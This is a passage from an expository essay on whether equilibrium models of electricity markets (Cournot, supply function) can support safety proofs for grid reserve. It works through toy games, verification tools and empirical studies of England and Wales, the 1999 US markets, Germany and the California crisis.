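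No pair of quantities is a pure equilibrium, in which each firm makes a definite choice, either here or with any line of up to about 57 MW. There is a mixed equilibrium, in which firms choose their output at random with particular probabilities. Anyone who used it for verification would have to treat the flow on the line as random, and would need some reason to think that real firms randomise with those probabilities instead of responding to each other in the cycle.

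In *The Competitive Effects of Transmission Capacity in a Deregulated Electricity Industry*, Borenstein, Bushnell and Stoft (1997) analysed the incentive behind this. Limited transmission can give a firm a reason to restrict its output so that the line into its area fills up. They also found that a line's effect on competition may be unrelated to the power that flows on it. In the two towns, a 60 MW line restores the Cournot equilibrium and lowers the price from $50 to $33.3, although it carries no power. In a model of the Californian market, built before the market opened, they found that at least one firm could gain by deliberately congesting the network.

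Even where an equilibrium exists, it depends on what firms expect the network to do. Neuhoff and colleagues (2005), in *Network-constrained Cournot models of liberalized electricity markets*, compared three research groups' models of north-west Europe, run on the same data. The results coincided when the groups assumed competition, but the predicted prices differed significantly when they assumed Cournot behaviour. The differences came from assumptions about the market's design, such as whether generation and transmission decisions happen together or in sequence, and about how generators expect their output to affect transmission prices and smaller competitors. EPRG's *Model Comparison Project*, the Cambridge page on the exercise, reports that the three models gave similar results once they used the same assumptions.

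So the groups had not miscalculated. The two-town example shows how much an assumption can change the result. With a 60 MW line, firms that expect the flow to adjust to their output produce 667 MW each at $33.3, while firms that take the flow as given produce 500 MW each at $50. Total output is a third higher in the first case, even though the plants, customers and line are the same and the flow is zero in both. A verifier can measure the line's capacity but has no comparable way to measure how a trading desk expects the flow to respond to its firm's output.

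*The Role of a Market Maker* (2014) compares three objectives for the operator in a Cournot model of a network, all meant to benefit consumers. How each objective accounts for system costs changes the generators' behaviour and the resulting equilibrium. An AI controller's objective could also change both.

### One game, three answers

A smaller game shows how having several equilibria, or none, affects a proof. Plant A is in a town, plant B is outside it, and a 200 MW line connects them. All 450 MW of demand is in the town. Each plant has 400 MW of capacity, and the firm that owns it can offer all of it or withhold 150 MW. The safety specification requires at least 100 MW of spare offered capacity that can reach the town. The table gives the two firms' profits in thousands of dollars an hour, with A's first.

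| | B offers fully | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A offers fully | 2, 2 | 5, 3 |
| A withholds | 3, 5 | 1, 1 |

If B offers fully, A makes 3 by withholding and 2 by offering, so it withholds. If B withholds, A makes 5 by offering and 1 by withholding, so it offers. B faces the same payoffs, so there are two pure equilibria, and in each exactly one firm withholds.

When B withholds, it still offers 250 MW, more than the line can carry. The town can draw on 400 + 200 = 600 MW and has 150 MW to spare, so the rule holds. When A withholds, the town can draw on 250 + 200 = 450 MW and has nothing to spare. A verifier that ignored the line would count 650 MW of offers in both cases and pass both.

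The game also has a mixed equilibrium. If its rival withholds with probability *p*, a firm makes 2 + 3*p* on average by offering and 3 − 2*p* by withholding. These are equal when *p* is one-fifth. If both firms withhold one-fifth of the time, neither can gain by changing, and the rule fails in 20 per cent of hours. The failure rate is therefore zero, 20 or 100 per cent depending on the equilibrium, and the payoffs don't show which to expect.

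### Some equilibrium or every equilibrium

Computer scientists call the study of such questions rational verification. It means checking whether a property holds when each part of a system pursues its own goal and the parts are in equilibrium, whereas ordinary verification means checking whether the property holds whatever the parts do. One can check whether the property holds in at least one equilibrium or in all of them. In the example, the reserve rule holds in at least one equilibrium but not in all.

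A proof that some equilibrium is safe is useful to a designer who can steer the firms towards it, for instance by publishing a recommended schedule that nobody would gain by ignoring. Otherwise safety needs the second form, a proof that every equilibrium is safe. The example of the two towns with the 50 MW line has no pure equilibrium, so every property holds in all of its pure equilibria, including both "the lights stay on" and "the lights go out". A verifier therefore also has to establish that at least one such equilibrium exists.

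EVE, a tool from researchers at the University of Oxford, can check whether an equilibrium exists, whether some equilibrium has a given property, and whether every equilibrium has it. Users describe each player's goal in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the plant always restarts eventually". Such goals suit software components better than generators, because a temporal-logic goal is either met or missed, whereas a firm cares how much money it makes. A modeller would have to replace profit with a goal such as "profit never falls below $2,000 an hour". EVE also looks only for pure equilibria, in games that go on indefinitely, so it can miss behaviour that occurs only in mixed ones. In the two-firm game, both firms never withhold together in a pure equilibrium, but in the mixed equilibrium they do so in 4 per cent of hours.

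PRISM-games can analyse games with monetary payoffs in which players move at the same time and chance affects what happens next. It computes Nash equilibria and correlated equilibria, in which players follow recommendations based on a shared random signal. When there are several equilibria, it selects one by a criterion such as the highest total payoff or the most equal division. A safety check needs the most dangerous equilibrium, which may be a different one. In the two-firm game, both pure equilibria have a total payoff of 8 and a gap of 2 between the firms, so these criteria can't separate them, although the reserve rule holds in only one.

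The tool's developers tried it on a scheme in which households on a small local grid agree to delay some of their consumption when load is high. They found that a household could do better by ignoring the scheme, and that a penalty removed this incentive. This is a good use of the method, because a flaw in the rules is worth knowing about even if nobody can be sure that households will exploit it.

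A national market is harder to analyse. Ten firms with ten possible offers each have ten billion combinations of offers in a single trading period, even before the model includes ramping, outages or later days. The number of combinations is not the only difficulty. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise, but Chen and Deng, building on work by Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, showed that finding one is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD, even with two players. Nobody knows a method that solves every problem in that class quickly.

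Checking all the equilibria is harder still. Gilboa and Zemel showed in 1989 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium in which a player sometimes takes a given action, such as withholding. If such an equilibrium exists, a verifier can present it and anyone can check it quickly, but no short proof is known in general for the case where none exists. This is a problem for schemes like the one Dalrymple and colleagues describe, which depend on certificates that others can check, because they need to certify that no dangerous equilibrium exists.

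When goals are written in temporal logic, the questions EVE answers are complete for doubly exponential time. In the worst case, the work grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where *n* is the size of the problem. That is about four billion steps when *n* is 5 and about 18 billion billion when *n* is 6. Simpler goals take much less computation. Markets with a special structure, like the straight-line model, can be solved with a formula, but the transmission lines, ramping limits and start-up costs that matter for safety tend to destroy that structure.

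### Firms that are close to equilibrium, or nowhere near it

Even if a verifier overcame these difficulties and proved a property for every equilibrium, the proof would apply only when firms play an equilibrium. Real firms make errors and stop looking for improvements when the gains are small, so a more realistic proof would also cover approximate equilibria. These have low exploitability, meaning that no firm could gain more than a small amount by switching to its best response.

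An error that loses a firm little money can create a large risk for the grid. In the safe equilibrium, A offers and B withholds. If A carelessly withholds in 1 per cent of hours, it loses $4,000 in each, or an average of $40 an hour over the year. Its owner might never notice the loss, but the town would be without reserve for about 88 hours a year.

Approximate equilibria can also account for errors in the payoffs. If the modeller knows every profit to within some amount δ, then any equilibrium of the real game is an approximate equilibrium of the modelled one, in which no firm can gain more than 2δ by changing its strategy. A verifier can check all of these approximate equilibria rather than only the exact ones. For example, it could check the weaker rule that the two firms never withhold together, considering only pure strategies. When both withhold, each could gain $4,000 an hour by offering,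 so the rule holds if the errors in the modelled profits are less than $2,000 an hour. A safety proof needs this kind of bound, although the bound still assumes that the firms are in a pure equilibrium of the real game.

Firms may not be in equilibrium. Suppose there are two equilibria, and in each a different firm withholds while the other offers fully. If each firm expects the other to offer fully, both withhold, and the outcome matches neither equilibrium. The offers that can reach the town then just cover demand, with no reserve. A check of every pure equilibrium would miss this case. Firms that meet daily would probably correct the mistake, but the grid has to survive the first day too. Newbery notes that models of learning give rather little reason to expect bidders to converge on an equilibrium. Evidence is needed to establish how far real firms depart from equilibrium, but a new controller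 or a new set of rules would give them another chance to misjudge each other.

A better rule can sometimes remove the need for them to agree. If A had to pay a penalty of $1,500 an hour for withholding, then when B offers, A would make $1,500 an hour after the penalty by withholding and $2,000 by offering. When B withholds, offering was already better. A would therefore do best by offering, regardless of what it expected B to do, and the town would keep its reserve. The proof would rest on A's wish for profit and a margin of $500 an hour, without assuming which equilibrium the firms had settled on. The margin has to hold in every hour. The German imbalance price was supposed to be a penalty of this kind, but in June 2019 it was too low.

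## How closely did equilibrium models match prices in ordinary market conditions?

The electricity market in England and Wales was an early test of the supply function model. When the government restructured the industry in 1990, National Power owned 47 per cent of generating capacity and PowerGen 30 per cent. Nearly all electricity had to pass through a daily auction called the Pool. Green and Newbery predicted high markups. They also simulated the entry of competitors by 1994. In the simulation, the new companies lowered prices somewhat, but only by building more power stations than the country needed.

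Prices did exceed marginal cost, but by less than such models implied. *Measuring Duopoly Power in the British Electricity Spot Market* (Wolfram, 1999) estimated markups both with and without cost data, and every estimate was well below what most models predict. *Market Power in the England and Wales Wholesale Electricity Market 1995-2000* (Sweeting, 2004) reprints some of Wolfram's figures as a Lerner index, which is the markup as a share of the price. The index averaged 0.24 up to March 1993, 0.26 in the next financial year and 0.21 from April to November 1994. The Cournot rule would give a firm with 30 per cent of sales an index of 0.75, even with a demand elasticity of 0.4, the highest of the estimates that Holmberg and Newbery cite.

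Wolfram considered three explanations: pressure from the regulator, the threat that high prices would attract new competitors, and financial contracts. According to Sweeting, Wolfram also found that the regulator's actions affected markups, but that large changes in contract cover affected them less than the theory predicts. The second finding counts against contracts, which would otherwise be the obvious explanation because official figures put contract cover at 97 per cent of output in 1990/91.

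Markups in later years fit the theory even less well. Between January 1995 and September 2000, the two firms' combined share of capacity fell from almost 65 per cent to less than 30 per cent, which should have lowered markups, but Sweeting's Lerner index rose from 0.04 in 1995/96 to 0.33 in 1998/99. The firms' two-year promise to the regulator to keep prices under a ceiling expired in April 1996. Their individual bids after that are consistent with tacit collusion, which a one-day equilibrium model rules out by assumption.

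The markups are also uncertain because they depend on how the researcher values fuel. Sweeting's index for 1995/96 is 0.04 if he uses the average fuel prices that power producers paid, but 0.31 if he uses commodity-market prices. The difference is about as large as the markups Wolfram measured. The rise to 1998/99 appears with either set of fuel prices, so the trend in markups is much better established than their level.

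Later models came closer. Crawford et al. (2007) used an auction model in which the firm that sets the price has different incentives from the others. The model predicted peak markups of 22 to 23 per cent, very close to Wolfram's estimates. However, Wolfram had published those estimates eight years earlier, and accounting for a known markup is easier than forecasting one.

### Three American markets in the summer of 1999

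In *Vertical Arrangements, Market Structure, and Competition*, Bushnell, Mansur and Saravia (2007) made a more detailed comparison. They simulated each of the 2,928 hours from June to September 1999 in California, New England and PJM, the market for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland. They chose that summer because it was the first after all three markets had opened and because the rules stayed fairly stable throughout.

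They estimated the large firms' marginal costs much as Sioshansi and Oren did in Texas, and took the output of nuclear and hydroelectric plants as given. Customers bought the same amount whatever the wholesale price, so the large firms' residual demand responded to price only through imports and, outside PJM, some smaller producers. They estimated that a 1 per cent rise in price added about 54 MW of supply from these sources in California, 14 MW in New England and 9 MW in PJM.

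For each hour, they set the residual demand curve to pass through the actual price and the large firms' actual output. They then calculated where on that curve the market would have settled if the firms had taken the price as given, and where it would have settled if they had played Cournot. This is a sensible way to study how firms behaved, but it can't forecast a future price because it needs that price as an input.

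The firms' commitments to retail customers mattered a great deal. Regulators had frozen retail prices, so these commitments worked like forward contracts, as TXU's did in Texas. In PJM, utilities had kept their plants and most of their customers, and the commitments covered about 85 per cent of output. The figure was about 50 per cent in New England, where utilities had sold many of their plants but often signed long-term supply contracts with the buyers. California's utilities bought mainly at spot prices, so its generators had almost no such commitments.

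The table gives prices in dollars per megawatt-hour for the 880 peak hours, from 11 am to 8 pm on weekdays.

| Market | Actual | Competitive | Cournot with commitments | Cournot without commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, mean | 43 | 35 | 45 | 45 |
| California, median | 35 | 31 | 40 | 40 |
| New England, mean | 55 | 42 | 55 | 280 |
| New England, median | 33 | 35 | 40 | 146 |
| PJM, mean | 97 | 35 | 87 | 1,000 |
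| PJM, median | 33 | 33 | 36 | 1,000 |

With commitments included, the Cournot model's mean prices are close to the actual means in all three markets. Without them, the model predicts that PJM prices reach the $1,000 cap in every peak hour, about ten times the actual average. Bushnell and colleagues could include the commitments because regulators had helped arrange them and the details were public. Where contracts are private, a modeller could make an error this large without knowing it.

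### Typical hours and expensive hours

Comparing medians gives a different result from comparing means. In PJM, the median actual price was $33, the same as the median competitive price, but a minority of very expensive hours raised the actual mean to $97. In New England, the Cournot mean was within 50 cents of the actual mean because the model's errors cancelled out. The model overstated ordinary prices, with a median $7 too high, and understated the most extreme ones, with a highest peak price of $455 against an actual maximum of $753.

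New England's highest price of the summer, $1,000, came in an off-peak hour. The Cournot model's highest price for any off-peak hour was $481. A verifier that checked only weekday afternoons would have missed the $1,000 hour.

To measure the fit hour by hour, Bushnell and colleagues used a variant of the R-squared statistic:

R² = 1 − Σ(actual price − simulated price)² / Σ(actual price)²

The usual version divides by squared deviations from the average price, so a model that predicts the average in every hour scores zero. Under this variant, the same model would score about 0.71 in California. The scores of 0.94 for Cournot and 0.92 for competition are therefore less impressive than they look, and would be roughly 0.80 and 0.73 on the usual scale.

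Cournot also scored higher in New England (0.82 against 0.69) and in PJM (0.78 against 0.18). Squaring gives the expensive hours most of the weight, so the PJM result is good evidence that the Cournot model accounts for many price spikes that the competitive model misses. The remaining errors are large. Their root mean square, a typical error that gives extra weight to big misses, is about $9 in California, $29 in New England and $60 in PJM, where the summer price averaged only $46.

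Bushnell and colleagues also tested the two models against each other by regressing the actual price on both simulated prices at once. If firms played Cournot, the Cournot price should have a coefficient of 1 and the competitive price a coefficient of 0. In peak hours, the test rejected the competitive model in all three markets and did not reject the Cournot model in any of them. The Cournot coefficient was 0.89 in California, 1.02 in PJM, and 1.69 in New England, where the Cournot model passed partly because the estimate was imprecise.

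In off-peak hours, which made up 70 per cent of the summer, the test still favoured Cournot in New England and PJM but rejected both models in California. California's average off-peak price was $24, compared with $26 under competition and $30 under Cournot. Over the whole day, its average price of $30 was closer to the competitive $29 than to the Cournot $35.

Start-up costs probably explain much of this. An owner may run a plant at a loss overnight to avoid paying to restart it in the morning, and a model that uses only marginal costs will then overstate the night-time price. New England had a further reason for low prices, because some large firms had promised retail customers more power than they produced and so gained when the wholesale price fell. In September's off-peak hours, the actual median price was $25.55, below both the Cournot median of $27.21 and the competitive median of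 $31.02.

PJM also had little transmission congestion that summer, and congestion is what equilibrium models handle worst. Prices differed between locations in only 19 per cent of hours, and in 90 per cent of hours the largest difference was under a dollar. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well a Cournot model would do when power lines are full.

### Two explanations of the same German prices

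A good fit might also come from the wrong model. Willems and colleagues applied both the Cournot and the supply function model to the German market in January and February 2006, using the same costs and demand for each. E.ON and RWE together owned about half of the capacity, and Vattenfall and EnBW about 15 per cent each. In both models, they varied how much power the firms had sold forward, and in the supply function model they also varied which of the many equilibria the firms played. They looked for the versions that best matched prices on the power exchange.

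The best Cournot version explained 82.5 per cent of the variation in prices and the best supply function version 83.6 per cent. These are ordinary R-squared values, so they are not comparable with the American scores. The table gives the best score for each model under two assumptions about fixed forward sales. The Cournot scores also allow for contracts that cover a share of whatever a firm produces.

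| Model | No fixed forward sales | 30% of capacity sold forward |
|---|---|---|
| Cournot | 0.692 | 0.825 |
| Supply function | 0.836 | 0.703 |

The Cournot and supply function models fit equally well only because they assume different amounts of forward contracting. Cournot would fit better if the firms had sold 30 per cent of their capacity forward, and the supply function model would fit better if they had sold none. Willems and colleagues did not know the real contract positions, so the fit could not show which model was right. To choose between them, a researcher would need to see the contracts, or find a time when only the contracts changed.

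The Cournot model also depended more than the supply function model on choosing the right level of contract cover. With no contracts of any kind, its score ranged from about −0.04 to −1.5, depending on how smaller producers responded to price. A negative score means that the average price would have been a better prediction. The supply function model's scores never fell below 0.19.

Neither score measures how well the models would forecast, because Willems and colleagues tuned the models on the same two months of prices that they used to judge them. They also set the highest demand curve so that 10 per cent of observations lay above it, and excluded those observations, which would be roughly 140 of the 1,416 hours in those months. This is a reasonable way to compare two models of ordinary trading, but the excluded hours matter most for safety.

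### From prices to power stations

In the American study, each simulated price lies on the same residual demand curve as the actual price, so an error in price can be converted into an error in output. In PJM, where imports hardly responded to price, a simulated price of half the actual one means that the large firms produce about 600 MW too much in the model, or roughly 1 per cent of the market's capacity. In California, where imports responded strongly, the same price error corresponds to about 3,700 MW, or 8 per cent of capacity. Even a 10 per cent price error in California corresponds to about 500 MW.

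Price fit was best in California, but a good price fit there is the weakest evidence that the model's output is also right. The Californian model could be within $4 of a typical peak price while its output was off by as much as a large power station produces. In PJM, the model's price could be off by hundreds of dollars even when its total output was nearly right.

Total output also doesn't show which plants produced it. Bushnell and colleagues compared each firm's simulated output with records from emissions monitors, and concluded that firms outside California were following more complicated strategies than the Cournot model assumes. In PJM, Mansur had earlier found that the two main firms with more power than their own customers needed cut their output, relative to the other firms, once regulators let them set their own prices. This supports the theory's account of firms' incentives, but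 it shows only the direction of the change.

The England and Wales market provides a more direct test of the Cournot mechanism. If firms raise prices by keeping cheap plants idle, more expensive plants have to run in their place. In *Did English Generators Play Cournot?*, Green (2004) ranked plants by cost, estimated how much each would have generated if the cheapest had always run first, allowing for breakdowns, and measured how much output the cheap plants had lost to more expensive ones. The loss averaged about 9 per cent of all generation under public ownership, in the three years from 1985/86, and just under 8 per cent in the first ten years of the Pool.

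Large-scale withholding should have pushed that figure up. The improvement is only weakly significant, and it is not significant if plants broke down more often than Green assumed. However, none of his alternative assumptions made the privatised industry look worse. He concludes that the evidence for large-scale withholding is weak and that models in which firms set prices would probably do better. A modeller could still have matched Pool prices with a Cournot model by adjusting the contracts. But that model would have attributed the high prices to idle plants, whereas the firms seem mostly to have offered their plants at high prices.

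For reserve, this mistake is on the safe side, since the model would count less capacity than the operator could call on. But firms sometimes withheld capacity. In 1991, PowerGen repeatedly declared that some stations would be unavailable the next day, which raised a payment linked to scarce capacity. It then declared them available again and collected the payment. In the summer of 2000, Edison withdrew 480 MW and returned it only after the regulator began an investigation. Green found no sign that such episodes raised average payments much for most of the 1990s, but the withdrawn capacity would still have mattered to an operator short of reserve on one of those days.

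The treatment of breakdowns shows most clearly how a model can estimate prices well but reserve badly. Bushnell and colleagues reduced every plant's capacity by its average failure rate, and they report that this barely changed their estimates of competitive prices. Suppose a market has ten 500 MW plants, each independently out of action 10 per cent of the time. The averaged model has 4,500 MW available in every hour, but three or more plants would be out at once in about 7 per cent of hours, leaving 3,500 MW or less. A verifier would have to model plant failures individually and would need evidence of how the remaining firms bid in those hours, when they have the most to gain from raising the price.

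## How did equilibrium models perform in the California crisis?

The California crisis was a much harder test of equilibrium models, because high prices lasted for a year, from June 2000 to June 2001, instead of a few hours at a time. Economists had simulated this market before it opened, and they studied it closely after it failed. The earlier studies were forecasts, which use only information available in advance, while the later ones were reconstructions, which use recorded fuel prices, demand and output to find the best-fitting model. The two need to be treated separately because a verifier that certifies a controller before it runs has to rely on forecasts.

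### The market and its collapse

California opened its wholesale market in April 1998. Each day the Power Exchange ran auctions for every hour of the following day, which handled 80 to 90 per cent of the power. The Independent System Operator (ISO) ran the grid, bought reserve and held a real-time auction to close any remaining gap between supply and demand. The state's three large utilities sold most of their gas-fired plants to five companies (AES, Duke, Dynegy, Reliant and Southern), each of which ended up with 16 to 22 per cent of the fossil-fuel capacity. Puller points out in *Pricing and Firm Conduct in California's Deregulated Electricity Market* that the market was not overly concentrated by antitrust standards.

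The utilities had to buy their power in these spot markets and resell it at a frozen retail price, which left them about $65 per megawatt-hour to pay for it. That looked like more than enough when wholesale power cost about $30. *California's Electricity Crisis* (Joskow, 2001) reports that nobody raised the possibility that wholesale prices might exceed the frozen price.

The utilities also had little protection against price rises. Wolak (2003), in *Lessons from the California Electricity Crisis*, estimates that their remaining plants could meet only about 40 per cent of their demand. Joskow blames the state regulator, which refused or restricted the utilities' requests to buy power through forward contracts. Wolak points out that the regulator only declined to guarantee that the utilities could recover the cost of these contracts, and that their unregulated sister companies could have bought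 them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1998 | The market opens. |
| July 1998 | The price of one type of reserve reaches $9,999.99 per megawatt. The ISO gets permission for a $250 price cap. |
| October 1999 | The cap rises to $750. |
| June 2000 | The average price reaches $120, compared with $24 a year earlier. |
| July–August 2000 | The ISO cuts the cap to $500 and then to $250. |
| December 2000 | The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) orders a "soft" cap of $150, which sellers can exceed if they show higher costs. |
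| January 2001 | Two utilities stop paying their bills and the Power Exchange stops trading. Rolling blackouts occur on two days. |
| March–May 2001 | More blackouts follow. Pacific Gas and Electric declares bankruptcy in April. |
| June 2001 | Prices begin to fall. |

The July 1998 episode involved reserve itself. In the market's first three months, the ISO paid less than $10 on average for a megawatt of replacement reserve, which is capacity available at an hour's notice. The price hit $2,500 on 9 July and $9,999.99 on 13 July. Wolak repeats a rumour that the bidder stopped there only because it thought the ISO's software couldn't handle a larger number. Between 9 and 13 July, the ISO halved its purchases of this reserve. A safety proof that took those purchases as fixed would have missed the bids' effect on how much reserve the ISO chose to hold.

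### The forecast

*An Empirical Analysis of the Potential for Market Power* (Borenstein and Bushnell, 1999) simulated the market with plant cost data from the regulated era and demand forecasts for 2001. It modeled the largest firms as Cournot competitors and smaller ones as price takers. The simulation covered six hours, ranked by demand, in each of four months.

Assuming the utilities still owned their plants and demand elasticity was 0.1, the price in the June peak hour was $420 under Cournot and $30 under competition. In the 150th-highest hour of that month, the two prices were $27 and $26, so a regulator looking at an ordinary June afternoon would have seen no sign of market power. In September, even the 150th-highest hour had a Cournot price of $932, compared with $34 under competition.

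The table shows how the peak-hour prices, in dollars per megawatt-hour, change with the assumptions.

| Ownership and demand | June, competitive | June, Cournot | September, competitive | September, Cournot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities keep plants, elasticity 0.1 | 30 | 420 | 125 | 4,829 |
| Same, with straight-line demand | 30 | 126 | 105 | 178 |
| Utilities keep plants, elasticity 0.4 | 35 | 58 | 69 | 90 |
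| Utilities keep plants, elasticity 1.0 | 44 | 46 | 60 | 61 |
| Utilities sell plants, elasticity 0.1 | 30 | 32 | 125 | 186 |

Changing the elasticity from 0.1 to 0.4 removes most of the June margin. The shape of the demand curve matters almost as much. In the first row, the elasticity stays at 0.1 at every price, so a firm with enough market power can keep raising the price. With a straight-line demand curve, customers become more sensitive as the price rises, and the September price is $178 instead of $4,829. There was no data to determine which curve was right, because nobody had seen how Californians would respond to such high prices, and the retail freeze meant that most of them would never face those prices.

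The last row is the closest to the market during the 2000 crisis, since the utilities had sold their plants by then. It gives a price of $32 for the June peak hour, while the actual average price for all of June 2000 was $120.

It would be unfair to call this simply a miss, because Borenstein and Bushnell were studying whether firms could raise prices, not forecasting the prices of a particular summer. They assumed summer gas prices of $2.31 to $2.50 per thousand cubic feet, but gas cost about $6 by late summer 2000. They also identified the right dangers, warning in the published abstract of significant market power in high-demand hours, particularly in the fall and early winter, when hydroelectric output is low relative to demand. In their sensitivity test, replacing average hydroelectric output with the higher output of 1995–96 cut the Cournot price in September's 150th-highest hour from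 $932 to $291. In 2000, low water in the Northwest reduced the hydroelectric power that California could import. In the working paper, Borenstein and Bushnell (1998) judged that their results made deregulation less attractive but did not suggest it would be a mistake.

The model was least useful for understanding the blackouts. In its December simulation, which assumed the plants had been sold, an hour with demand of about 30,000 MW had a Cournot price of $28, barely above the competitive price of $27. In January 2001, demand peaked at about the same level, but the average price was $290 and there were blackouts on two days. Expensive gas explains part of that price, but not why the state ran short of power at a level of demand that was easily met in the model.

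The model couldn't have produced a blackout, because its customers always cut their consumption enough to balance the market. In the June peak hour, they bought about 44,700 MW at a price of $420. When Borenstein and Bushnell divided some of the gas plants among new owners, the price fell to $64 and customers bought 51,900 MW. Customers in the model therefore gave up about 7,200 MW as the price rose, but most real customers paid the same frozen price either way and had no reason to use less, so the operator would have faced a shortage of the whole 7,200 MW.

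### The reconstructions

After prices rose, economists had several years of hourly data. Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002), in *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, calculated what the price would have been in each hour if no firm had tried to raise it. They ranked the gas-fired plants by cost and simulated random breakdowns 100 times for each hour. They then found the cost of the last plant needed after counting nuclear, hydroelectric and imported power. They used importers' bids to determine how imports responded to the price.

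Spending on wholesale power rose from $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 to $8.98 billion in the summer of 2000. "Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market" attributes 59 per cent of the increase to market power, 21 per cent to higher production costs, and 20 per cent to the larger profits that plants with low running costs would have earned even under competition. From June 1998 to October 2000, the excess of prices over the competitive level accounted for a third of all spending.

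These figures measure the gap between actual and competitive prices. They don't test Cournot or any other model of how firms created the gap, which Borenstein and colleagues say also includes the effects of mistakes and confusion. They found that, at a given level of demand on the state's own gas-fired plants, late-summer margins in 2000 were not dramatically different from those of the two previous years. But average demand on those plants rose from about 5,700 MW in late summer 1999 to 10,000 MW a year later, mostly because imports fell by nearly half. A modeller who could predict snowfall in the Northwest and the price of gas might therefore have been able to predict firms' behaviour fairly well.

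Puller tested the Cournot model directly, using data from 5 to 6 p.m. each day. This hour falls in a long stretch of high demand, when plants have had time to reach full output, so he could ignore ramping limits. He estimated the supply curve of smaller producers and importers to find the residual demand facing the five large companies. He then simulated how those companies would serve it under three assumptions.

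| Assumption | Actual price minus simulated price ($) |
|---|---|
| Competition | 16.22 |
| Cournot | 3.28 |
| Joint monopoly | −52.03 |

The Cournot model was accurate on average. Its difference from actual prices is small enough to be chance (p = 0.18), but the other two differences are not. Its largest error came just as the crisis began, from June to August 2000, when actual prices averaged $43 above Cournot, a statistically significant difference. Those three months account for the whole $3.28 average difference, and prices in the remaining months must have averaged roughly a dollar below Cournot.

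He also estimated conduct, the degree to which firms held back output, by adding a parameter θ to the Cournot condition:

*P* − *C*′(*q*) = θ × *m* × *q*

Here *m* is the slope of the residual demand that the five companies faced together. Firms take the price as given if θ is 0 and play Cournot if it is 1. Five identical firms acting as one monopolist would have a θ of 5. The estimate of θ for April 1999 to November 2000 was 0.97, the same as for the preceding nine months, although the average margin had risen from about $11 to $27. Conduct had stayed the same while residual demand became less responsive to price. For June to November 2000 alone, the estimate rose to 1.54 and the average margin to $74.

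A θ of 1.54 is still far from joint monopoly. Puller could not rule out some tacit collusion by Southern and Dynegy, whose individual estimates were significantly above 1. Dynegy's estimate is unreliable, however, because he lacked output data for its small peaking plants. *Changing Conduct with Changing Demand*, a paper from the Brattle Group consultancy, argues that suppliers did coordinate in 2000. Hidden contracts could also have affected Puller's estimates. If Duke had sold some output forward, as many people believed, the true Cournot price was lower than the one Puller calculated, and actual prices were even further above it.

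Puller's results were not forecasts, because he used actual demand and gas prices and fitted the supply curve of smaller producers to the same months he was studying. He also built each company's cost curve from the plants that were running in each hour. If a company had declared a plant broken to raise the price, his simulation would have treated the plant as unavailable and calculated how the company would use the rest. This is reasonable in a study of pricing, but a verifier mainly needs to know how many plants will be available, which the simulation does not predict.

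The price cap hides some of the remaining error. Puller excluded days when the price hit the cap from his conduct estimates, because the Cournot condition doesn't hold on those days. They made up about 8 per cent of his observations for 2000, mostly in August. He kept them in the price comparison, but lowered any simulated price above the cap to the cap. When the actual and simulated prices were both at the cap, they matched whether or not the model was right about the firms.

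As in the summer of 1999, a model could fit prices well and still have a large error in output. In the second half of 2000, a 10 per cent error in price corresponded to an error of about 7 per cent in the five companies' output.

### Withheld or broken?

When every plant is running, the price has to rise above the marginal cost of the last one to ration the available supply, so a high price doesn't prove that anyone withheld power. The Cato Institute's *Mismeasuring Electricity Market Power* argues that most studies of market power in electricity misapply the gap between price and marginal cost. Joskow and Kahn (2002), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Pricing Behavior in California's Wholesale Electricity Market*, therefore examined how much the plants produced in the summer of 2000. They found that in high-priced hours, a significant amount of capacity produced much less than it could have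 sold at a profit. The ISO's reserve purchases could not account for the difference.

One exception was a company that had apparently sold most of its output forward. Joskow and Kahn found no significant evidence that it withheld output. This fits the theory that forward contracts weaken the incentive to withhold, though the evidence comes from a single firm.

Harvey and Hogan objected that simulations of this kind are sensitive to their assumptions. The objection has some force, because the supply curve is very steep when demand is near capacity, so a small error in costs or available plant can greatly change the estimated competitive price. For example, plants around Los Angeles had to hold permits for the nitrogen oxides they emitted. By September 2000, according to Joskow, the permits added $30 to $40 to the cost of a megawatt-hour from a typical steam plant and $100 to $120 from a peaking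 turbine. An economist who left out the permits would have mistaken their cost for market power.

Joskow and Kahn included the cost of the permits and still found a large gap between actual and competitive prices for most of the summer. Other results make it unlikely that missing costs explain the whole gap. Puller found that in 22 per cent of cases a company had spare capacity while the price was more than $30 above its marginal cost, and he thought it highly unlikely that his cost estimates were wrong by that much. Borenstein and colleagues found margins of about 2 per cent in the winter and early spring of both years, which would be odd if they had overlooked a large cost. They put start-up costs at less than 1 per cent of the profits they attributed to market power.

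The evidence of error is better for hours of low demand. Kim and Knittel (2004), in *Biases in Static Oligopoly Models*, report that in 45 per cent of hours the price was below the marginal cost estimated by Borenstein and colleagues, probably because of start-up costs. But that error makes margins look too small, so it can't explain the large margins of 2000.

On balance, the evidence favours withholding as a substantial cause of the high prices, but it is weaker on whether any given plant was idle on purpose. Joskow and Kahn themselves conclude that either the plants had unusual operational problems or their owners were holding them back. Southern California Edison, which sponsored their research, had a stake in the findings because it was one of the utilities paying the high prices.

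The same dispute arose again in the winter, when much more capacity was out of service. Between November 2000 and May 2001, as much as 15,000 MW was out at a time, about 35 per cent of the plant in the ISO's area. Joskow puts this at roughly double the usual rate. Owners said they had run the plants too hard in the summer or were fitting pollution controls. FERC audited several plants, many of them by telephone, and found no evidence of strategic shutdowns, but the General Accounting Office later criticised the audit. Wolak compares a declared outage to an employee calling in sick, because the employer can hardly prove that the employee could have worked.

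A proof about reserve on a given day doesn't depend on why a plant is out, because the megawatts are missing either way. The reason matters for changing the rules, since a contract or a penalty might bring back a plant that its owner is withholding, but not one with a cracked boiler. It also matters for estimating how likely outages are. The usual calculation treats breakdowns as independent, which makes many at once very unlikely. If owners choose some of their outages, those outages would not be independent, because owners have most reason to withhold a plant when others are already down.

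### Conduct outside the models

Firms and utilities also took actions that no Cournot or supply function model of the market included. Some of these would have had little effect on a well-designed safety proof, but others would have invalidated it.

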